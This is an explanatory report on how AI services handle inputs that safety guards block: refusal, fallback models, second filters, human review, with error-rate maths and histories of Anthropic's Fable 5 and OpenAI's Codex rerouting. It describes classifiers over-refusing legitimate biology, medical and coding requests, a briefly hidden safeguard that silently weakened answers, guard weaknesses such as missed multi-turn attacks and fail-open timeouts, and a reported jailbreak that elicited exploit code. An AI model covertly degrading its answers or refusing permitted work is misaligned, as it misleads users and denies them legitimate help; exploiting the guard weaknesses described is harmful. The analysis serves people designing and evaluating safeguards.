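# Rerouting blocked inputs in guarded AI services: secondary filters, fallback models and availability

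## What a guard does, and what can happen after it blocks

Many companies that offer a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, put a guard in front of it. The guard is an automated check that reads an input and either allows or blocks it. It is often a smaller language model instructed to recognise, for example, requests for malware or weapons, or attempts to trick the main model into breaking its rules. Another guard may check the main model's answer before the user gets it.

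When a guard blocks an input, the service can refuse the request, run another check, pass the request to a less capable model, or hold it for a person to review. Services use the alternatives to refusal because guards make mistakes, and because harmful requests are usually so rare that even a fairly accurate guard can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

### One request through the pipeline

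Suppose a purchasing clerk asks her company's assistant for a quotation on gas detection tubes, an ordinary workplace-safety product, and names the toxic gas they detect. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes how the Databricks data and AI platform handles such a message. The gateway, the software through which all traffic passes, extracts the text of the clerk's latest message and sends it to the input guards. Up to three blocking guards run at the same time. Each returns a yes-or-no field called "flagged" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A "yes" from any one guard blocks the request, whatever its confidence score.

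If no guard flags the message, another guard may rewrite parts of it, for instance by replacing an e-mail address with a placeholder. The message then goes to the model, the output guards check the model's answer, and the clerk gets her quotation. If an input guard flags the message, the gateway ends the request and returns an error without running the main model.

These guards receive one message at a time, without the earlier conversation, the attachments or the company's standing instructions to its assistant. The guard therefore has no information that a question about toxic gas came from a procurement tool, unless somebody has written that into the guard's own policy. An attacker can also build up a harmful request gradually over several messages, which Databricks lists as something this type of guard cannot detect.

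To do more than return an error, a service also needs a router and a fallback path. The router is software that decides which model gets a request. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the documentation for one such router, shows how an operator can name a backup for when a model's provider rejects a request under its content policy. The fallback path consists of the fallback model that answers in place of the first one, any secondary filter that checks the blocked input again, and the computing capacity to run both.

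Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built a router of this type into its service. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a developer can turn it on by adding one parameter to a request. If a safety classifier (Anthropic's term for a guard) then declines the request, the service runs it again on another Claude model and returns a single response that names the model that answered. By default, the fallback model depends on the category of the block. For some categories Anthropic recommends no fallback, so the refusal stands. Developers can instead list up to three fallback models themselves. If all of them also decline, the user gets the last refusal.

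This checking happens while the user waits, which limits how large a guard can be and how thoroughly it can check. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe the guard that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. They wanted 90% of guard calls to finish in under 100 milliseconds. The smallest model they tried had a median time of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set. The model they deployed took 95 milliseconds and approved 99 to 100%. It also approved 15% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 11% for the smallest model, but Uber accepted this because it wrongly blocked far fewer legitimate requests.

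### Two kinds of error, and what to divide by

A false positive is a legitimate input that the guard blocks. A false negative is a harmful input that it allows. Both depend on what counts as harmful, which operators define differently. Pal and colleagues let the owner of each agent decide whether to block harmless questions unrelated to the agent's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. If the owner decides to block such questions, allowing one counts as a false negative.

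Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. For Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, that scope includes "dual-use" work such as virology, which can serve medicine or weapons. A classifier that blocks a virologist with a legitimate purpose is therefore working as Anthropic intended, but the virologist still loses access to the model. The purpose of the request is a better basis for judging how well a service treats its legitimate users, and by that measure this block is also a false positive.

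The rates based on these errors have different denominators, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The false-positive rate is the share of *legitimate* inputs that the guard blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of *harmful* inputs that it allows. The block rate is the share of *all* inputs that it blocks, rightly or wrongly.

An operator can read the block rate from the logs. Measuring the error rates takes more work because someone has to establish which blocks were right, and Pal and colleagues warn against treating block rates as estimates of error rates. The block rate does set an upper limit on wrong refusals as a share of all requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a later Anthropic guard, reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so it wrongly refuses at most 5 in every 10,000 requests. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests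 got past the guard.

Availability here means the share of legitimate requests that get a usable answer in time. This is stricter than the usual engineering measure, which counts whether the servers respond. Anthropic returns a block with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and marks it as a refusal inside the response. A monitoring tool that counts only error codes would therefore miss legitimate requests that were blocked.

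### A block, a missing verdict and an outage

Three different events look the same to the user. The guard may have blocked the message. It may have returned no verdict because it timed out, crashed or hit a rate limit (a cap on requests per minute). Or it may have allowed the message, but the model behind it was down.

The operator needs a separate rule for each event because each provides different information. A block is evidence against the request, though often weak evidence. When the guard returns no verdict, the operator has no evidence either way and must either let the input through unchecked (fail-open) or stop it (fail-closed). In a model outage, the guard has already cleared the input, so sending it to another model of similar capability raises few new safety questions.

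Providers' signals for these events are easy to misread. Databricks returns HTTP status 400, the code for a faulty request, when a guard blocks. When a guard times out, the request also stops, but with the error code DEADLINE_EXCEEDED. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud, also lists status 400 for a blocked prompt. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, however, the request completes unfiltered, and the only sign is an error marker in an otherwise normal response. An application that looks only for a 400 would treat that unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

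Uber's system rejects prompts that exceed a length cap before its guard model runs. Pal and colleagues report that 2.1% of production prompts exceed this cap. To a user, the rejection looks like a block, but it means only that the prompt was too long.

Developers can configure a router to handle such cases separately. LiteLLM has separate fallback lists for content-policy violations, for inputs too long for the model, and for all other errors, such as rate limits. Anthropic's built-in fallback runs only when a classifier declines a request. If the requested model returns a rate limit, overload or server error, Anthropic passes that error to the developer unchanged, so developers who use this feature still need a plan for outages. A more dangerous mistake is to write a custom rule that tries the next model after any error. If the provider reports blocks as errors, that rule will forward blocked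 inputs as though the first model had crashed.

A model can also decline a request by itself, with no guard involved. Anthropic gives both kinds of refusal the same stop reason, so a developer has to check another field to see which classifier, if any, blocked the request. "Fallback" can also mean a backup for the guard's own model. On Databricks, an operator can set up a backup that takes over when the guard's usual model returns a rate-limit or server error. This backup supplies the missing verdict rather than answering the user.

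### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
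| All requests | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

The guard blocks about 2.1% of requests. Of the 20,930 blocked requests, 19,980 (about 95%) are legitimate. If the service refuses every blocked request and nothing else goes wrong, availability is 98%, meaning that one legitimate request in fifty gets no answer.

Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. The guard is right about 95% of the harmful requests and 98% of the legitimate ones, yet most of its blocks are wrong, because 2% of a very large group is many more people than 95% of a very small one. Write *p* for the harmful share of traffic, *c* for the share of harmful requests that the guard catches and *f* for its false-positive rate. The legitimate share of everything blocked is then

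*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

For half of the same guard's blocks to be correct, harmful requests would have to make up about 2.1% of all traffic, roughly twenty times the share in the example.

The 2% false-positive rate is realistic for some guards. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guards for encrypted prompts, found that Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%). Two other guards in the same test rejected 0.06% and 0.17%, but stopped fewer attacks. In production, Pal and colleagues put Uber's false-positive rate below 1%. At exactly 1%, with the rest of the example unchanged, 91% of blocked requests would still be legitimate. To bring that share under half, the guard would have to block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand while still catching 95% of the harmful ones.

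Guards do much worse on difficult material. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 26.8% and a false-negative rate of 15.6% for its own guard, pooled over a suite that includes harmless prompts chosen to provoke wrong blocks. Error rates on ordinary traffic should be lower, but an average of 2% can hide groups of users whose rate is many times higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of Anthropic's guards, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on general chemistry questions and 26.05% on expert-level ones. At that rate, the guard might have wrongly blocked one in four of a working chemist's questions. Larger classifiers narrowed the gap.

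Published precision figures (the share of alerts that are correct) need the same care, because they depend on how many of the test cases are harmful. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, on a set where 8.1% of cases were rogue. Its best detector caught 95.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. On the example's traffic, where one case in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% would be. Even on a test set, a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise many wrong alerts. In *SkillGate* (2026), a study of malicious add-on files for coding agents, one scanner flagged only 0.73% of harmless files, but these made up 11 of the 38 files it flagged.

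### What redirection gives back, and to whom

Refusing all 20,930 blocked requests would turn away 19,980 legitimate ones, which is the main reason to reroute blocked inputs. If a fallback model gave all of those legitimate requests a usable answer in time, availability in the example would rise from 98% to 100%.

The service also redirects the 950 blocked harmful requests, because it cannot distinguish them from the legitimate requests it blocked by mistake. Redirection therefore restores service to legitimate users but gives harmful inputs another chance. Without redirection, 50 harmful requests a day get past the guard. If one in ten of the 950 then obtains a harmful answer on the fallback path, the total rises to 145.

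Anthropic knowingly made this tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. It had judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. In August 2026 the company released a more precise classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the fallback model, Opus 5. Because Opus 5 is weaker in biology, it gives less help to attackers and also to drug researchers, for whom Anthropic concedes Fable 5 is not yet usable.

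## Choosing where a blocked input goes

A service can do seven things with an input that its guard blocks. It can refuse the input, check it again, pass it to a less capable model, have the same model answer under tighter instructions, make the user wait for a slower check, give it to a person, or let the strongest model answer if the company has verified who is asking. These options differ in how much service they restore to legitimate users and how much help they give attackers.

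### The seven destinations

A plain refusal gives an attacker nothing and costs almost nothing to run, but it disrupts legitimate users. How much it disrupts them depends on where they meet it. Someone typing in a chat window can reword the question, but an unattended program usually can't, so a single refusal may stop a job that has been running for hours.

A secondary filter that is slower or better informed than the first guard can release a blocked input that looks harmless, and the user then gets the original model's answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a version of this. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage. If the second filter clears a harmful input by mistake, the user gets the original model's full help, so the value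 of sending blocked inputs to a second filter depends on the error rates of the two filters in sequence.

A blocked input can go to a less capable model, which can answer immediately and well enough for many requests. An attacker then gets whatever the weaker model can provide and does not refuse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to send inputs blocked from some of their strongest models to less capable ones.

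An older approach keeps the same model but changes its instructions. *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) ran two copies of one model. The guard copy had the operator's full rules, sorted each query into "no violation", "potential violation" or "direct violation", and added a short tip on how to handle it. The main copy was instructed only to be helpful. It followed the tips to answer queries with no violation and to politely decline direct violations. The guard copy responded to potential violations itself, after rechecking its first assessment against the rules.

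On Mixtral-8x22B, the largest model tested, this raised the share of unsafe prompts that got a safe response from 60.8% to 97.0%, across about 1,740 prompts. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 100% to 8%, though that test used only 50 harmful requests. Wrong refusals of harmless prompts fell from 0.8% to zero. Smaller models did worse. On Mistral-7B, the attack still succeeded 38% of the time, and wrong refusals rose from zero to 10.4%. When Manczak and colleagues sent every Mistral-7B query down the route for doubtful inputs, unsafe responses fell by a third and wrong refusals by more than half, but the helpfulness score dropped from 4.01 to 3.5 out of 5.

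Those models are old now, and AI judges did the grading. The model that answers a doubtful query also keeps all its capabilities, so only its instruction-following prevents a harmful answer. Using a better model doesn't automatically remove this weakness in the design.

A service can also keep the request with the strong model and make the user wait while a slower check runs. If the check clears the request, a legitimate user waits longer but gets an answer of the same quality. OpenAI does this and also lets users choose a faster, weaker model instead of waiting.

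Human reviewers can weigh context that an automated filter never receives, but they are slow and expensive. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the guard blocked 20,930. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 700 hours, or 87 eight-hour shifts, and 95% of the inputs reviewed would be legitimate. Human review suits services that have few blocks, high stakes and staff already on hand.

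*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an experimental system that sorts patients by urgency and works in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. When the model can't classify a case, the system tells staff to triage the patient by hand and writes nothing to the queue. An earlier build used a keyword matcher whenever no model was configured. The matcher sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message, so the developers removed it. They don't give the exact rates because no one can now reproduce them with the original script.

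Verified access depends on the user as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to patch a system or from someone who wants to break into it. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. Approved users are still prohibited from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without authorization.

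Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences. It also gives a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. These arrangements give professionals the full capability that a fallback model lacks. But they help only people who have applied and qualified, so they do little for a student who needs an answer the same day. They also make approved accounts more valuable to steal.

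### How OpenAI rerouted Codex requests

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the model's safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. Separate classifiers monitored for suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has less cyber capability. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number.

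The checks applied to whole accounts, and a developer whose account had lost GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI accepted that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. A developer whom the classifiers flagged by mistake would then get one weaker answer, whereas an error about an account can affect everything the developer does until somebody corrects it.

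OpenAI had changed the design by the time of its GPT-5.6 models. An OpenAI help page describes an additional automated check on some cybersecurity and biology requests. The user sees a notice that the check can take extra time. If the system classifies the response as safe to provide, the response continues. Otherwise the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". If the option appears, the user can retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less intelligent model that doesn't use the additional check.

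In the February design, OpenAI decided that users would get a weaker answer, but the later design lets them choose between a slow answer and a weaker one. Attackers can make the same choice, so the later design is safe only if Luna lacks the dangerous capability or has other safeguards that work. OpenAI states that changing models doesn't bypass its other safeguards, but the help page includes no test results for Luna.

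If an account has recently sent many cyber or biology requests that OpenAI's systems rate as potentially risky, the additional check may still run on every request it sends to two of the models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. This is temporary, but further risky activity can extend it. A security researcher who uses the service heavily may therefore have to wait for an answer to a question unrelated to security.

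### How Anthropic routes by subject

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the route for each category of block in the company's apps, and its developer documentation adds the default for programs. Together they give this picture for autumn 2026:

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
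|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | No recommended fallback | Refused | Refused |

Anthropic treats extracting a model's reasoning as a form of distillation, which means using one model's output to train a competing model. At launch, it rerouted Fable 5 requests flagged for distillation to Opus 4.8. In its developer documentation, it now recommends no fallback for reasoning extraction and tells developers to change the prompt. A refusal inconveniences legitimate developers relatively little here, because Anthropic offers summaries of the model's reasoning through a separate setting and still allows ordinary requests for an explanation.

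Anthropic's apps switch a blocked conversation to another model by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. If users turn automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

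Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5, confirms that fallback is off in the company's developer API until a developer turns it on. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals in biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction even when the model has produced no output. It does this to deter large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and says these categories have the fewest false positives. A biologist whom the classifier blocks by mistake may still have to pay for both the refusal and the fallback answer.

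### When a weaker model is a safe destination

A fallback model must either lack the particular capability that the guard restricts or have effective safeguards of its own. A lower overall ranking isn't enough, because the model could still answer the dangerous request that the guard blocked.

Anthropic's routing table follows this logic. Opus 5 receives Fable 5's blocked biology requests because, although it is better at biology than Opus 4.8, Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own blocking classifiers, and its flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. When Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in biology, Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 the fallback. A more capable model may need classifiers in an area where its predecessor did not, so operators have to repeat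 the assessment with every new model.

The relevant test runs dangerous tasks against the whole service with the fallback switched on. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber evaluations, but for that test Anthropic had set the service to refuse blocked requests instead of redirecting them. The system card reports that with fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8. So an attacker whose requests are blocked can still get roughly Opus 4.8's level of help, subject to that model's own safeguards.

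Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That may be true of the most dangerous requests, but one of the Fable 5 cases below shows that it can't be true of everything a deliberately broad guard blocks.

A weak fallback is no safer than a strong one when the harm comes from mistakes. The keyword matcher in *KinyaMed* couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, but it was dangerous because it was bad at recognising critical patients. In a service like that, a safe fallback has to be at least as reliable as the model it replaces.

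### The blocking threshold

The choice of destination also affects how suspicious a request should look before the guard blocks it. Suppose the guard's score can be converted into a probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *L* be the harm done if the strong model answers a harmful request, *c* the loss from blocking a legitimate one, and *r* the share of *L* that still occurs when a harmful request is redirected. The value of *r* is 0 if a refusal gives the attacker nothing, and 1 if the fallback model helps the attacker as much as the strong model would.

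Allowing the request has an expected cost of *pL*. If the service blocks it, legitimate users bear an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and the surviving harm adds *prL*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *prL*.

Subtracting *prL* from both sides gives *p*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Collecting the terms in *p* then gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / [*c* + (1 − *r*)*L*].

The following values are illustrative, with *L* set at 1,000.

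| Destination | *c* | *r* | Block when *p* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 10 | 0 | 0.99% |
| Fallback that removes most of the harm | 2 | 0.1 | 0.22% |
| Fallback that removes little of the harm | 2 | 0.9 | 1.96% |
| Fallback with the full dangerous capability | 2 | 1 | 100% |

If blocked requests are refused, blocking is worthwhile once about one in 100 requests of that kind is harmful. If they go to a fallback that removes 90% of the harm, the threshold falls to about one in 450. A fallback that is safe and serves harmless requests well therefore justifies stricter blocking. Under the same assumptions, a fallback that lets through more than 80% of the harm justifies less blocking than refusal would. If it lets through all of the harm, blocking is not worthwhile.

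The service should refuse the most suspicious requests even though it has a fallback. In the example, refusal has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*), while the safer fallback has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*) + 100*p*. Refusal has the lower expected loss when *p* exceeds 8/108, or about 7.4%. An operator using these values would allow requests with *p* below 0.22%, redirect those between 0.22% and 7.4%, and refuse the rest. For the same reason, an operator might give no fallback to categories where the guard's flags are usually right or where refusal hardly inconveniences legitimate users.

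*L* is the least certain estimate. If a harmful answer could contribute to a biological weapon, *L* might be a million instead of a thousand. The threshold for the safer fallback would then drop to about one request in 450,000, which almost any biology question could exceed. People who disagree about whether a guard is too strict may reason the same way but estimate the worst case very differently.

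Stricter blocking also offsets part of the fallback's benefit. In the example, a wrong redirection harms a legitimate user one fifth as much as a wrong refusal. If the lower threshold produces more than five times as many wrong blocks, legitimate users as a group end up worse off than they were with refusals at the higher threshold.

### Fable 5's record against the formula

Anthropic has not published values for *L*, *c* or *r*, so Fable 5's history can test the direction of the argument but not the size of the threshold.

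The launch on 9 June 2026 fits the predicted direction. Anthropic called a response from Opus a far better experience than an outright refusal, which implies that *c* is low. It tuned the classifiers conservatively and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cyber classifiers to block some requests it knew were likely to be benign, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. However, Fable 5 was also more dangerous than earlier public models, and a higher *L* lowers the threshold too, so the launch doesn't show how much of the extra strictness came from having a fallback.

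The 5% average included large differences between subjects. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. This was a small test by one person at one point in time, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's later statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

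On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By 30 June it had trained another classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

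The formula, applied to each request alone, doesn't support this classifier. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. For these requests *r* is close to 1, so sending them to Opus 4.8 removes almost none of the harm, while legitimate programmers still incur *c*.

Anthropic's argument for blocking the probably harmless requests inside the safety margin depends on how attackers adapt. A minor jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the safeguards in some narrow way, may reach only those requests. Without a margin, the same jailbreak might reach something dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for some margin, but it doesn't establish how wide the margin should be, and the 99% figure covers only one technique. The classifier was also part of Anthropic's response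 to the export controls, so one benefit was presumably getting the model back into service.

Users complained at both stages. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". After the July relaunch, *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software development tasks. These complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, because satisfied users have less reason to post, but they match Anthropic's warning about coding requests.

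*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements from before the August biology update. Called through the API, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research abstracts. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Opus 4.8 refused no more than 0.4% of the questions in any of the text sets. When the researchers removed the clinical framing from the refused RareBench prompts, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

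In Okonkwo and colleagues' eight benchmarks, none of the 1,945 refusals led to an answer from another model. They contrast this with Anthropic's description of automatic fallback, but it is consistent with the API's default, which is to refuse. The result shows a problem with applying one threshold everywhere. Anthropic tuned the classifier for a service in which most blocked users would get an answer from Opus, but API users without a configured fallback faced the same strict classifier and received only a refusal when blocked.

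On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 36 incorrectly. Opus 4.8 and the two other models in the study all answered 215 of these 258 questions correctly. Even if those 215 include all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, Opus 4.8 answered at least 179 of the refused questions correctly. Rerouting the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would therefore have raised the score from 79.7% to about 94% or higher.

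Retraining the classifier can also reduce the burden on users. The update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. When a classifier gets better at recognising harmless questions, fewer of them exceed the same threshold.

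Raising the threshold could also have produced the 85% reduction, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. Anthropic reports verifying that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no before-and-after figures for missed requests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from the classifier getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

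### Visible and silent redirection

A service also has to decide whether to tell users that it has redirected their request or weakened the response. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but with a hidden safeguard for work on frontier language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* reproduces the original wording, which stated that users would not see these safeguards and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods, which included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

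Researchers and developers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, described the hidden safeguard as damaging. It called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them.

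Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune, as Goldman reports. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the system card's changelog records the new behaviour in an entry dated 11 June. Anthropic explained the original choice in a longer statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic had thought a hidden safeguard could be narrower, produce very few false positives and ship sooner.

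This is a real advantage, and the spokesperson warned that users might experience more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers. But although hiding the safeguard may reduce the number of wrong blocks, it makes each one much more harmful, which raises *c* in the formula. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and build on it. Someone comparing models will record the wrong result. Neither has any reason to report a mistake, retry on another model or apply for verified access, so the developer loses complaints that would help it find its errors.

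OpenAI also began rerouting Codex requests when only an early test version of Codex's command-line tool told users about the switch. Other versions were due to add notices within days, and API request logs showed which model had answered. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently change models when it offers the faster model.

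## Adding a second filter: what it does to the error rates

A second filter can return wrongly blocked requests to the original model, but it also makes mistakes. The rule for combining the two filters' verdicts determines whether the service ends up with more wrongly blocked users or more missed attacks.

### Confirmation and screening

In confirmation, the second filter checks only inputs the first guard blocked, and the block stands only if both flag the input. In screening, the second filter checks only inputs the first guard allowed, and the service blocks an input if either flags it. Databricks' parallel guards, any one of which can block a message, are a version of screening. If three such guards each wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate messages and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly block 5.9%.

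Write *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the shares of harmful inputs that the two filters catch, *f*₁ and *f*₂ for their false-positive rates, and *p* for the harmful share of traffic. The first filter's block rate is then *B* = *pc*₁ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

| | Confirmation | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful inputs caught | *c*₁*c*₂ | 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) |
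| Share of legitimate inputs wrongly blocked | *f*₁*f*₂ | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
| Share of traffic the second filter checks | *B* | 1 − *B* |

In confirmation, an input stays blocked only if both filters flag it, so their probabilities of flagging it multiply. In screening, a harmful input gets through only if both filters miss it, so their probabilities of missing it multiply.

In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the first guard catches 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Suppose the second filter catches 90% and wrongly blocks 5%.

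| | First guard alone | Confirmation | Screening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 19,980 | 999 | 68,931 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 50 | 145 | 5 |
| Extra checks | 0 | 20,930 | 979,070 |
| Availability if blocks are refusals | 98.0% | 99.9% | 93.1% |

This second filter is worse than the first by both measures, but when used for confirmation, it clears 95% of the 19,980 legitimate requests that the first guard blocked. It also clears 10% of the 950 harmful requests that the first guard caught, so 95 more harmful requests reach the strong model. Using the same filter for screening takes almost 47 times as many extra checks as confirmation. Screening catches 45 more harmful requests than the first guard alone but wrongly blocks another 48,951 legitimate ones.

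Odds make it easy to calculate how likely a request is to be harmful after a confirmed block. Dividing *c* by *f* gives a filter's likelihood ratio, which is 47.5 for the first filter and 18 for the second. Before any check, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of about 1 to 21 after the first filter flags it, and multiplying again by 18 gives about 1 to 1.2 after the second does. A request flagged by two independent filters is therefore still slightly more likely to be legitimate than harmful.

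Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive the same rule for a different task, deciding whether a simulated attack on an AI system has succeeded. They assume a pattern-matching scorer that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly reports success for 30% of failed ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, only about 14% of the scorer's positive reports are correct. Adding an independent judge that recognises 85% of successes and wrongly reports success for 10% of failures raises that figure to 57%. It also lowers the share of successful attacks that the system reports, from 90% to 76.5%. These results are calculated from assumed rates, not measured.

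### The same false-positive budget

The example keeps each filter's threshold fixed, so the two rules have very different false-positive rates. Operators often set a limit on wrong blocks first, then choose thresholds that stay within it. If the limit is 5% and the filters' mistakes are independent, each filter in a confirmation pair could have a false-positive rate of about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. Each filter in a screening pair would have to stay near 2.5%.

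Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared the two rules under a 5% budget in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026). They studied models that take an image and a text together, so the danger can depend on both. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. Their first filter was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model had already computed. The second ran the model again with a safety policy wrapped around the request, then applied a probe to the result. They chose the thresholds on separate calibration data and tested on images that had not been used to train or calibrate either filter.

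The table shows results for SmolVLM2, a small open model, on two test sets. Each cell gives the share of harmful inputs caught, then the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged.

| | VSCBench | MSSBench | Added time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe alone | 34.9% / 2.4% | 40.3% / 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Safety pass alone | 10.1% / 5.4% | 26.0% / 3.3% | 223 ms |
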